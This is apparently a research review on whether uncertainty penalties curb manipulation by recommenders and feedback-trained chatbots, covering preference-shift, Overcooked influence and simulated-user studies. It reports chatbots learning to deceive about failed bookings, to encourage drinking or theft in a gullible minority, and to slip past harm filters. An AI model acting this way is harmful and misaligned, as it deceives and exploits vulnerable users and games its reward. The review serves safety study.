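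In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot with a risk-averse controller reduced its uncertainty about a person in another way, by moving away from her. Its predictions were then accurate, but it never learned how its own movements affected her, and its model did worse on held-out data. Avoiding people is one way not to manipulate them, but a recommender can't do this because it has to show users something.

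### When the trusted change is the wrong standard

Carroll and colleagues admit that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so their penalty will also reject policies that may be safe. They did not measure how many. This is a particular problem for helpful changes, since a policy is penalized for leading a person to a beneficial new interest unless a random feed would have led her there too.

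A random feed is also a questionable stand-in for how preferences would shift naturally. In the experiment, the catalog was spread evenly around the circle, but on a real platform, random slates would reflect whatever people upload most. If that were outrage or gambling videos, the "natural" shift would be toward them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences. One of them judges outcomes by natural preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would never pursue it if left alone. An assistant could persuade him to, but he would then dislike the life. His natural preferences favor becoming a poet, so this objective rewards the assistant for persuading him. The objective in the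 2022 experiment also counts current engagement, which would partly offset this incentive.

One alternative is to forbid any influence on preferences. In most of the 2024 examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this rule. Another proposal allows influence only when the result would be at least as good as inaction under every preference the person could come to hold. This proposal is pessimistic about which preferences should be used to judge the result, whereas MOPO is pessimistic about what will happen. It can also leave inaction as the only acceptable policy.

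Carroll and colleagues assume in this analysis that the system knows people's possible preferences and exactly how they change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even without uncertainty. In one example, a recommender can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his preferences at the time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure scores +100. A system that maximizes the total of these scores therefore gains from exposing him at least three times, and knowing exactly how he will change makes this plan more reliable.

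Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems will shape preferences and propose limits on how far they may do so. One limit, on regret, permits a policy only if the person, judging by her final preferences, would not strongly prefer a readily available alternative. This would allow the physics lectures. But a thorough manipulation can also produce someone who regrets nothing, which is the 2024 analysis's objection to judging by final preferences. Partly for this reason, Kanwal and Tran combine the regret limit with others. Their proposal is so far a theoretical sketch.

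### The search for a direct test

The 2022 experiment did not include an uncertainty penalty. Ten searches, nine of a preprint archive and one of the web, found no experiment that applies such a penalty to a model of changing preferences and measures manipulation, though one may exist.

The closest studies each cover part of the combination. Zhang and colleagues penalize uncertainty in a learned user model, but they measure engagement and the variety of recommendations. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) model how recommendations change people's tendency to consume harmful content. They look for policies that balance clicks against harm, using an objective that includes harm directly and does not rely on uncertainty. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026)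 trains a policy against a learned model of engagement that responds to changes in a user's history. The policy earned more reward than the alternatives in simulated sessions of ten turns, but the learned model assigned that reward, so the comparison cannot show whether the policy exploited the model or would have manipulated real users.

Some indirect evidence suggests that pessimism could suppress manipulation by accident. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* finds that offline methods can learn good behavior even from a badly specified reward, and attributes this to pessimism combined with a favorable bias in how people collect data. If the logs contain mostly good behavior, a policy that stays close to them will behave well regardless of the reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalizes a policy for visiting situations and taking actions in different proportions from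 a base policy, and this improved the true reward in every environment it tested. Both results suggest that staying close to an existing recommender would limit manipulation only if that recommender is benign.

A policy that starts out benign may still harm people if it keeps learning after deployment. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model offline at three levels of conservatism, then let it keep learning against an ensemble of reward models. The task was mathematics, so they could compare the reward with the true answers. The more conservative the offline training, the more the model later gained reward without getting more answers right. With only three levels, this ordering would occur by chance one time in six. The experiment also involved no users.

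A researcher could run a direct test in the 2022 environment, where each training run took less than half an hour on a laptop. They could train several user models on the same logs, subtract λ times the models' disagreement from engagement, and score the resulting recommenders by the simulated people's true initial and natural preferences. The test would need one set of logs from a random recommender and another from a recommender that already pushes people toward 270°. If the penalty works only by keeping the new policy close to the old one, a larger λ should reduce the preference shift with the random logs and preserve it with the manipulative ones.

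## Overcooked: influence assembled from ordinary logged behavior

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) trained a computer player to cook with a human partner in a video game, using only records of two people playing together. Their training method was pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, but the computer player still learned to steer its partner in a way that, they report, appears nowhere in the records.

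The study is therefore useful evidence on how much helpful new behavior pessimism blocks. It is weaker evidence about penalties on user models, because the basic method has no separate user model. The method learns the value of each action directly from the logs, where the partner's response is part of what happens next.

### The kitchen and the logs

In this simplified version of *Overcooked*, two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them.

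People tend to play this game well because its rules are simple, so Hong and colleagues created some bad teamwork. They recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps under the normal rules. In five more games, one player also got a small reward for moving ingredients to counters. The other player didn't know about the reward and had trouble predicting what the first would do.

The researchers then replaced the recorded rewards with those of the task they wanted the agent (the computer player) to perform, so that logs from one task could train a policy for another. Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* describes two such tasks. Soups earned double points in "human-deliver" if the human partner delivered them, and in "tomato-bonus" if they contained tomatoes and no onions. The human partners did not know these rules, so the agent could score well only by getting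 them to do things they had no particular reason to do.

### Stitching

*Stitching* means combining parts of different recorded sequences into one that nobody performed. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that earlier offline methods mostly do this implicitly, through how they compute values.

Suppose the agent is holding a plate, a soup is ready, and it would help if the partner served it. In one recorded game, a player puts a plate on a counter near her partner by mistake, and the partner doesn't serve with it. In other games, a player finds a plate nearby and uses it to serve the soup. No recorded game shows one player putting down a plate and the partner then serving with it, but the recordings share a situation, a plate near the partner with a soup ready, which is enough to connect the two steps.

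Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted total of points after taking action a in state s. As an invented example, suppose that in eight of ten recorded cases with a plate nearby, the player delivered the soup ten steps later. With double points for the partner's delivery and a discount factor of 0.99, Q for putting the plate down is 0.8 × 40 × 0.99¹¹, or about 28.7. If the agent can deliver the soup itself in ten steps, Q for doing so is 20 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 18.1. So the agent should put the plate down, although the recorded player who did so gained nothing.

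Under the normal rules, the partner's delivery is worth only 20 points and putting the plate down about 14.3, so the agent should deliver the soup itself. The logs are the same in both cases, and the reward determines whether the agent scores more by influencing the partner.

### The conservative term

Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL). Like ordinary Q-learning, it adjusts each Q(s, a) toward the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. To prevent overestimates for actions missing from the logs, it also minimizes the term

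α(E[log Σₐ e^Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a)]).

The sum runs over all six actions in a logged state, while the second average uses only the actions that players took. The weight α sets how strong the pessimism is, much as λ does in r̂ − λu. Minimizing the first part lowers values, especially the highest ones, and the second part raises the values of logged actions.

For one action in one state, the slope of this term is α(p − b). The share of logged players who took the action in that state is b, and p is e^Q(s, a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all six actions. If all six values are equal, each p is about 0.17. An action that players took half the time then has a slope of −0.33α, so training raises its value. An action they never took has a slope of 0.17α, so training lowers its value. If that value were higher, p would be larger and training would lower the value more strongly.

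None of this depends on the order of actions. Putting down a plate is familiar in the first situation, and whatever the agent does next can be familiar too, so the term need not lower the value of the combination, even if the whole sequence is new. The penalty λu works the same way, because the total penalty on a path is the discounted sum of the penalties on its steps. With λ = 1, twenty familiar steps with a u of 0.05 each add up to a penalty of at most one point, however unusual their order.

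The same researchers' follow-up, *Offline RL with Observation Histories* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2023), makes the distinction exact with a measure of coverage called C*. This is the smallest number such that no state-action pair is more than C* times as frequent under the best policy as in the logs. C* can be modest even when no one has performed the best policy's full sequence of actions, but no finite C* exists if the best policy takes an action that no one ever took in that state.

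In the earlier example of four videos, the new helpful course is an unfamiliar action, so stitching does not help with it, though it could help with a new order of familiar videos.

### What the state leaves out

Stitching works only if different games pass through the same or similar states. If the state were the full history of a game, two games would almost never share a state. With ten possible observations per step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 observations. In the follow-up, Hong and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of a standard pessimistic method grows with the number of possible histories, and therefore exponentially with the length of the task.

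Their remedy is a compact summary that treats two histories as similar if they lead to similar rewards and futures. In the *Overcooked* study, the researchers wrote the summary by hand as 64 numbers, including the positions of the partner, the pot and the nearest plate relative to the agent.

Such a summary makes stitching possible on the assumption that whatever it omits doesn't matter. A person who finds a plate beside her once may pick it up, but after the fifth time she may be annoyed and ignore it. If the summary leaves out the earlier plates, the estimated value of the stitched sequence will be too high. The conservative term would not correct this error, because each moment on its own resembles the logged data, so a new sequence can avoid the penalty even if the person would not respond as the logs suggest.

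### Tests with human partners

Ten people played with the trained agents in two layouts, *Asymmetric Advantages* and *Forced Coordination*, where passing items across a counter often helps. Hong and colleagues recorded 30 games of 400 steps for each combination of layout and method. One comparison method imitated all the recorded play, and another imitated only the ten highest-scoring recordings. According to Science News, a third ignored the human data and had agents practice with each other.

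Offline reinforcement learning outperformed both kinds of imitation on the standard task and the new ones. It averaged 220 on human-deliver, about 50 percent above the best comparison method, and 165 on tomato-bonus, about double the alternatives. The larger advantage on new tasks makes sense, because imitation copies what people did when pursuing a different reward.

A higher score could also mean that the agent did its own share of the work better. Hong and colleagues address this with an example from one game. The agent puts a plate near its partner and leaves to fetch ingredients, and the partner drops her onion to serve the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the logs and found no instance of this strategy, though players had sometimes picked up a plate by mistake and put it on a counter.

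The example shows that the influence happened, but not how much it contributed to the score. If an ordinary delivery still earned 20 points, an average of 220 could come from 5.5 soups delivered by the human or 11 delivered by the agent. Counting who delivered the soups under each method would help settle this. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist who was not involved in the study, told Science News that he wished the researchers had better documented both the behavior in the training data and how the method changed what people did. Readers need the documentation of the training data to judge the claim that the strategy is new, because someone has to decide how similar a recorded event must be to count as the same strategy.

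The comparison methods did not include offline reinforcement learning without the conservative term. The results therefore show that pessimism allowed useful new behavior, but not that it contributed to the higher scores.

The logs were also unusually suitable because the secret reward for moving ingredients to counters led people to leave things where a partner could reach them, which is close to what passing a plate requires. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on varied behavior in the data.

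### Estimating the partner's strategy

Some influence depends on what the partner is about to do. Standing in front of the onions is useful only while she is heading for them. In the second part of the study, Hong and colleagues therefore gave the agent an estimate of its partner's latent strategy, a hidden state z that determines how she currently behaves. The next state depends on z, and z can itself change in response to the agent's actions:

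s′ ~ P(s′ | s, a, z) and z′ ~ P_z(z′ | s, a, z).

Nobody labeled the strategies in the logs. A recurrent neural network, the encoder f, reads the recent history h and produces a probability distribution over z. A second network, the decoder d, uses z to predict what happens next. Training maximizes

E[log d(s′ | s, a, z)] − KL(f(z | h) ‖ p₀(z)).

The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second discourages abrupt changes in the estimate, because p₀ is the distribution from the previous step. For *Overcooked*, a simplified decoder predicts only which of the six actions the partner will take. The encoder takes the last four states and represents z as eight numbers. CQL then learns Q(s, a, z) instead of Q(s, a), so the same action can have different values with different partners.

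The encoder and decoder amount to a small user model, but the agent does not train on rollouts from it. The conservative term also does not add a penalty when the estimate of z is uncertain. The method would treat a confident but mistaken estimate of the partner's intentions like any other estimate.

For this part, Hong and colleagues used two layouts in which players can block each other, *Open Asymmetric Advantages* and *Counter Circuit*, and recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps on each. One player knew that tomato-only soups earned double, while the other knew only that she was missing some information. This difference encouraged the informed player to try different ways of influencing her partner. The logs therefore probably contain deliberate influence, and the researchers do not claim that the strategies learned from them are new.

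The same ten people then played with the agents. The version that estimated z scored well above imitation and above CQL based on the current state alone. It also noticeably beat a version that received the same history but did not learn to predict the partner's behavior. Science News reported that inferring the partner's strategy raised scores by roughly 50 percent on average. In one example, the agent blocked the onions until its partner turned to the tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

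Hong and colleagues call this long-term influence, but their evidence comes from single games of 400 steps. A partner who turns away from a blocked shelf may have changed only her route. One could test for lasting influence by having the agent stop blocking the shelf and checking whether the partner kept choosing tomatoes.

### Help, coercion and harm

The experiment tested only helpful influence. The reward was the team's score, so the partner benefited when the agent succeeded, even though she didn't know about the bonus. In that setting, the result is encouraging because a pessimistic method found a useful strategy that goes beyond the logged behavior.

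The same calculation could produce harmful influence if the reward were different. A shop's logs might show that a countdown clock got people to open an offer in some sessions, and that people who had just opened an offer accepted an expensive extra in other sessions. Stitching could combine the two into a sales tactic that nobody designed. If both steps were common in the logs, the conservative term would do little to stop it.

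A poorly chosen reward can hinder even cooperative agents. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained *Overcooked* agents with simulated teams and found that directly rewarding handoffs could lead agents to pass items back and forth without making progress on the soup. Their own method, which they tested with 30 people, rewards an agent for moving the team toward patterns typical of high-scoring teams. The study does not test pessimism because the method learns from simulated teams rather than human logs.

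*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) also tested harmful influence on people, but by a different method. It rewarded an assistant for lowering teams' scores in a trivia game, and the assistant did this effectively by using a learned model of the players' trust.

People would reject some forms of help. Micah Carroll, who led the work on preference shifts, told Science News that people have no way yet to tell a system which kinds of influence they accept. Someone might welcome an argument for a strategy but object to being forced into it, and blocking a cook's path could count as coercion. The conservative term cannot distinguish coercion from acceptable influence, since blocking a cook and handing her a plate can both consist of familiar moves. A penalty on preference shifts might also miss the coercion, because a blocked cook may still want the onions.

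*Correlated Proxies* penalizes a policy for departing from a trusted policy's mix of situations. This penalty can catch an unusual pattern made of ordinary actions, but it can also block a helpful one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examines this problem in small grid worlds by comparing a safe policy, one that exploits a flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. It penalizes each policy by λ times its distance from the safe policy and checks whether any value of λ ranks the policy trained on the true reward first.

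Suppose the flawed reward gives the safe, exploiting and good policies 10, 20 and 14 points, at distances of 0, 4 and 2. The good policy beats the safe one only if 14 − 2λ exceeds 10, so λ must be below 2. It beats the exploiting policy only if 14 − 2λ exceeds 20 − 4λ, so λ must be above 3. No λ satisfies both conditions, which was also true in many of the grid-world cases.

Hong and colleagues warn that steering people toward better performance can hurt them if the agent has the wrong objective, and they call for agents with "proper uncertainty", especially about human values and preferences. CQL does not model this uncertainty. It penalizes the estimated value of actions that are rare in the logs, but it optimizes the reward as if it were correct.

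## Simulated feedback: manipulation aimed at a susceptible minority

A chatbot can answer each user differently, so it can manipulate a few people while treating everyone else well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model learned to do this when only 2 percent of its users rewarded harmful answers. The users were all simulated, and the models were fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

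### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues built four environments and had another language model write about 128,000 opening situations for them.

| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user tells a chatbot therapist about a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence | Encourage the behavior |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants a ticket or a room, but the booking tool fails where she can't see it | Claim success, or talk her out of booking |
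| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political-questions | A user asks a question that reveals her politics | Agree strongly, however extreme her view |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, simulated most of the users and predicted how they would rate each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini replaced it in the action-advice setting, where Llama was not realistic enough. The chatbot being trained was usually another copy of Llama, and training three Gemma-2 models gave similar results.

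The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from individual examples labeled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten highest-rated became thumbs-up examples and the ten lowest-rated became thumbs-down ones. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising.

Before training, Llama gave almost no harmful answers outside action-advice. When every user gave exploitable feedback, it learned harmful behavior within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was like a temporary loan, and advised her how to hide it.

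### Targeting 2 percent of users

Williams and colleagues considered it unrealistic that everyone in therapy-talk would reward bad advice, so they divided these users into two groups. The chatbot saw notes about each user, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The independent users' simulated ratings did not favor encouragement.

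When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while still answering the others appropriately. The researchers' blog post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, adds that the share of susceptible users barely affected how much harm they received. It argues that the number of examples matters rather than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris from a tiny fraction of its training text.

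The selection of examples may also have helped. Among 160 conversations, about three would involve a susceptible user. If those three received the highest ratings, they would make up 30 percent of the thumbs-up examples.

In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both groups, some notes described susceptible users as gullible, while others differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the rest liked blue. The chatbot learned to target susceptible users faster with the color notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both groups started with identical messages and notes, so the chatbot could identify susceptible users only by talking to them. It acted harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and, because it sometimes guessed wrong, in 20 percent of conversations with the others, who would not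 reward it.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language missed the problem. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. These tests don't include the cues that trigger the harmful answers.

### Real weaknesses or the simulator's instructions

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and users who take the harmful step in action-advice have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. But their argument requires only that a small minority of real users give feedback like this, and they offer several reasons to expect that some will. People like to hear their views confirmed, they rate answers before they see the consequences, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may deliberately reward bad behavior, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a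 small amount of malicious feedback can spread false information to all users.

The objection is that the simulated users reward harm because the designers prompted them to. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the environments and published the prompts. In one therapy-talk example, the prompt given to the rating model describes a user who would like to drink and wants a reason to justify it. A model that follows this prompt will tend to favor encouragement, whatever real drinkers would do. The designers also tied susceptibility to a visible trait, and such a link may be much harder to find in real people.

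The ratings also depend heavily on which model gives them. When Eshuijs and colleagues had a second language model rate the same answers, the two ratings were within one point of each other only 12 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for scores of how harmful the answers were.

The chatbot therefore learned real manipulation, rather than exploiting a simulator artifact, only if some real people give such ratings. A company could investigate this with its existing logs. Independent reviewers would mark the harmful answers, and analysts would check whether the same people repeatedly gave them a thumbs-up, more often than chance would explain. They would then test whether a model could identify such people from their earlier messages. Asking these people weeks later how the advice had turned out would help separate harmful answers from ones the reviewers merely disliked. The researchers'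 case would be much stronger if the same identifiable people kept approving answers that left them worse off. If the approvals were scattered at random, the simulated minority would look like an artifact.

A randomized experiment would give better evidence, but Williams and colleagues point out that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to collect feedback would be expensive and could be unethical. A more limited study could follow the example of *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which measures manipulative behavior by language models and changes in people's beliefs and actions in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. To find a susceptible minority, such a study would also need to collect ratings from the same people over several conversations.

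Evidence from real services supports part of the argument. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing chat models for a live service, reports that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore learns to score flattery highly, and the developers decided against training directly on its predictions. But people may click at the end whatever the chatbot says, so this does not show that they are vulnerable to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who notice the flattery, stop conversing with the chatbot, and use it only for practical tasks. If such users also stop giving ratings, the ratings in the logs will be more favorable to flattery than users are overall.

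### Analysis: an uncertainty penalty with a rare group

The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. The original experiments trained directly on the simulator's ratings and had no learned user model whose uncertainty a designer could penalize. Suppose instead that a company learns a user model from its logs and uses it to train a chatbot for people who are tempted to drink.

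Two percent of users are susceptible. They rate sound advice at 5 and encouragement to drink at 9, while other users rate the same answers at 8 and 2. The earlier chatbot encouraged drinking in 2 percent of its conversations with each group. Let the ensemble disagreement u be 2/√n, where n is the number of records for a given answer and group, and let the penalty weight λ be 10. The table shows the predictions for susceptible users.

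| Conversations in the logs | Answer | Records | Predicted rating | u | Penalized rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Sound advice | 196 | 5 | 0.14 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | Encouragement | 4 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| 1,000,000 | Sound advice | 19,600 | 5 | 0.01 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | Encouragement | 400 | 9 | 0.1 | 8 |

With the smaller logs, the penalty prevents the manipulation, even though the user model correctly predicts that these users would reward it. The penalty no longer prevents it once the logs contain 19 records of encouragement, which takes about 47,500 conversations. A service with a million conversations a day would reach that number in just over an hour. The share of susceptible users stays at 2 percent throughout, which fits the blog post's point that the number of examples matters.

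As long as the penalty protects susceptible users from manipulation, it also blocks new responses that would help them. If the logs contain only four examples of a new, supportive way of talking about drinking, it gets a penalized rating of −2, even though susceptible users would rate it at 8. These users may need such improvements most, but the penalty on anything new is especially large for them because they are rare.

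An average over all users can hide both problems. A chatbot that encourages only susceptible users has an average rating of 8.02, compared with 7.94 for one that gives everyone sound advice. With the smaller logs, its average u is a reassuring 0.04, even though the prediction for susceptible users rests on four records. With the larger logs, a report that 2 percent of answers are harmful could mean that every susceptible user gets a harmful one.

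Averaging can also protect people if the user model itself can't tell the groups apart. It would then predict 2.14 for encouragement and 7.94 for advice, so the chatbot would give everyone advice. The chatbot would encourage everyone only if more than 60 percent of users were susceptible. Personalization removes this protection. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges that a model that learns a person's preferences and emotional vulnerabilities could tailor manipulation to that person.

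### Mitigations

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of preferred and rejected answers. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy-talk, even when the safety data made up 75 percent of the training data. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer could easily conclude that it had worked.

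They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, using a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale. In another version, they turned the rejected answers into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version worked best in every case.

In therapy-talk, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. According to the blog post, this happened because mildly harmful answers received higher ratings than harmless ones among the remaining conversations. The chatbot extrapolated from that difference, and eventually the filter was rejecting almost every therapy-talk conversation. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by questioning a trip because of the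 weather. The filter missed this even though it had access to the failed booking and instructions to treat hidden errors as deception.

An uncertainty penalty might help in therapy-talk, because filtering keeps the most extreme answers out of the training data. It would probably help much less in booking-assistance, where the discouraging answers pass the filter and enter the training data. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

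KTO also has a constraint that discourages the chatbot from moving too far from a reference model. Williams and colleagues list a value of 0.1 for β, the parameter that sets the constraint's strength. Harmful behavior emerged anyway. A stronger constraint might have slowed it, but a limit on the average distance can easily allow large changes in the answers to a small group of users. If the chatbot's answers to 2 percent of users reach a distance of 20 from the reference model's and its other answers stay the same, the average distance is only 0.4.

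Staying close to the original model can also block improvements. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot may then inherit biases that conflict with what users want. Increasing the reward for preferred answers can overcome those biases, but also makes the chatbot more likely to exploit flaws in the reward.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) directly penalizes deception over a whole conversation. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, this penalty does not shrink as the logs grow. However, it requires a measure that can detect the deception, and the booking chatbot learned a form of influence that its filter did not detect.

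### Follow-up experiments

Later work mostly accepts the finding. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), for example, lists it among the evidence that training on feedback can induce manipulation. Eshuijs and colleagues tested when this happens by training 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on versions of the therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions environments. Half of their simulated users were susceptible, so the study does not test the claim about a susceptible minority of 2 percent.

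They used a different training method, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same message and reinforces the better ones. They argue that a model is less likely to learn a rare harmful answer this way than when it is trained on the highest-rated conversations from a large pool.

The researchers measured how much more harmful the answers to susceptible users were than the answers to other users. Larger models had a smaller gap in therapy-talk (rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and gap), but a larger gap in the other two environments, action-advice (0.81) and political-questions (0.72).

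To explain the reversal, the researchers made action-advice more like therapy-talk in stages. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist alone removed the link between larger model size and more targeting. The pattern came close to that of therapy-talk only after they also stated users' vulnerabilities in the notes and removed differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond more cautiously to explicit signs of vulnerability but are better at exploiting subtle ones, such as a user seeking approval in a message.

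These results bear on the objection about the simulator. The simulated users did not force the chatbots to cause harm, since safe answers could also earn high ratings in therapy-talk, and asking the user questions tended to raise ratings. But a few changes to the prompts and messages altered which models caused the most harm, so the rates in any one environment are weak evidence of the rates on a real service.

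The protection that larger models showed in therapy-talk came from their safety training. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no such training targeted susceptible users about as much as the smallest chat models. Like a recommender that stays close to an earlier policy, a chatbot that builds on its own past answers is safer only if those answers were good. Checking those answers before training may not reveal the risk. Three chat models from the Qwen family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all started therapy-talk with no gap between susceptible users and others, but by the end the 4-billion model had a larger gap than the family's two smallest models.

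## Language-model user simulators: errors that many models share

Language models now play the customer in much of the training and testing of assistants. Uncertainty is harder to estimate for these simulators than for user models learned from clicks, because a prompted language model has no set of logs to compare a conversation with. A designer can instead measure ensemble disagreement by having several language models play the same customer and checking how much the results differ.

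Using more than one simulator works if the models make different mistakes. It caught one simulator's peculiarities in an experiment with two models, but a comparison with real people suggests that many simulators also share errors.

### An agent that learned its simulator's habits

*LOGIGEN*, from researchers at Baidu and Tsinghua University, generates practice tasks for customer-service agents. In one, an employee wants to book a business trip, and any flight over $1,000 needs a manager's approval. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, so the agent can't succeed just by pleasing the customer. But the simulated customer can make the task easier by volunteering information or hinting at the next step.

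The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent twice against customers played by DeepSeek-V3.2, once with the simulator's temperature T at 0.1 and once at 1.0. Temperature controls how random a language model's wording is. The model raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 70 and 30 percent at T = 1.0, the second appears about once in 4,800 times at T = 0.1. The low-temperature customer therefore reacts nearly the same way every time.

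The agent trained at temperature 0.1 earned more reward, and earlier, than the agent trained at 1.0. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a set of retail, airline and telecom tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the low-temperature agent's scores stayed high throughout training. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, they rose and then fell. On the retail tasks, they peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, although the training reward did not reveal the problem. The scores of the agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

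Model exploitation would produce diverging curves like these, but so could a milder problem, in which the agent got used to one way of talking without getting any undeserved hints. Counting the hints in the conversations would help to separate the two. Some of what the agent learned did not carry over to a second language model, but the experiment included no people, so it does not show how the agent would have done with real customers.

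More varied customers helped. But a higher temperature only brings out behavior that is already fairly likely under the model. If DeepSeek-V3.2 almost never plays a customer who loses patience, it will rarely do so at T = 1.0 either. The researchers call temperature a first step and suggest using several different models as simulators and adding interruptions and more varied personalities.

An uncertainty penalty could have helped here if it had measured the gap between the agent's scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1. That gap grew during training, and penalizing it might have steered the agent away from habits that worked with only one of the models. The researchers did not try this. Repeated samples from DeepSeek-V3.2 at T = 0.1 would have been almost identical, so a penalty on their spread would have been small even while the agent was overfitting to them.

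### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with real people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers, following the same instructions that τ-bench gives its simulators. Three people did each task, and each filled in a survey afterwards. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so differences in the results come from the customers.

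The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave the agent fragments, such as a name and a ZIP code, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, in the same role, wrote full, polite sentences and finished in three turns.

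To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues introduce the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

The four D terms cover communication style, how the customer gives information, how she asks for or gives clarification, and how she reacts to errors. Each is an average over several countable features. If a feature has the value M in the simulator and H in people, its score is

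200 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

A polite expression such as "please" appeared in 49.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3 percent of people's, for a score of 47.6. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people across five levels of task difficulty. Eval measures how close the simulator's survey answers are to people's.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had a USI of 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Claude-Opus-4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. A simulator could also be accurate in one respect and poor in others. Claude-3.7-Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, the same as the groups of people had with one another, but its USI was only 60.3 because its conversational behavior was so different from theirs.

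Zhou and colleagues describe simulated feedback as uniformly more positive than people's, but their detailed results for GPT-5.1, which they consider representative, are a little more mixed. Its ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 55 percent of the scale for seeming human and by 18 percent of the scale overall. It also gave more positive answers about using the agent again, but was slightly less likely than people to mark the task as completed. Training an assistant on such ratings could leave its manner unimproved even when real customers find it robotic.

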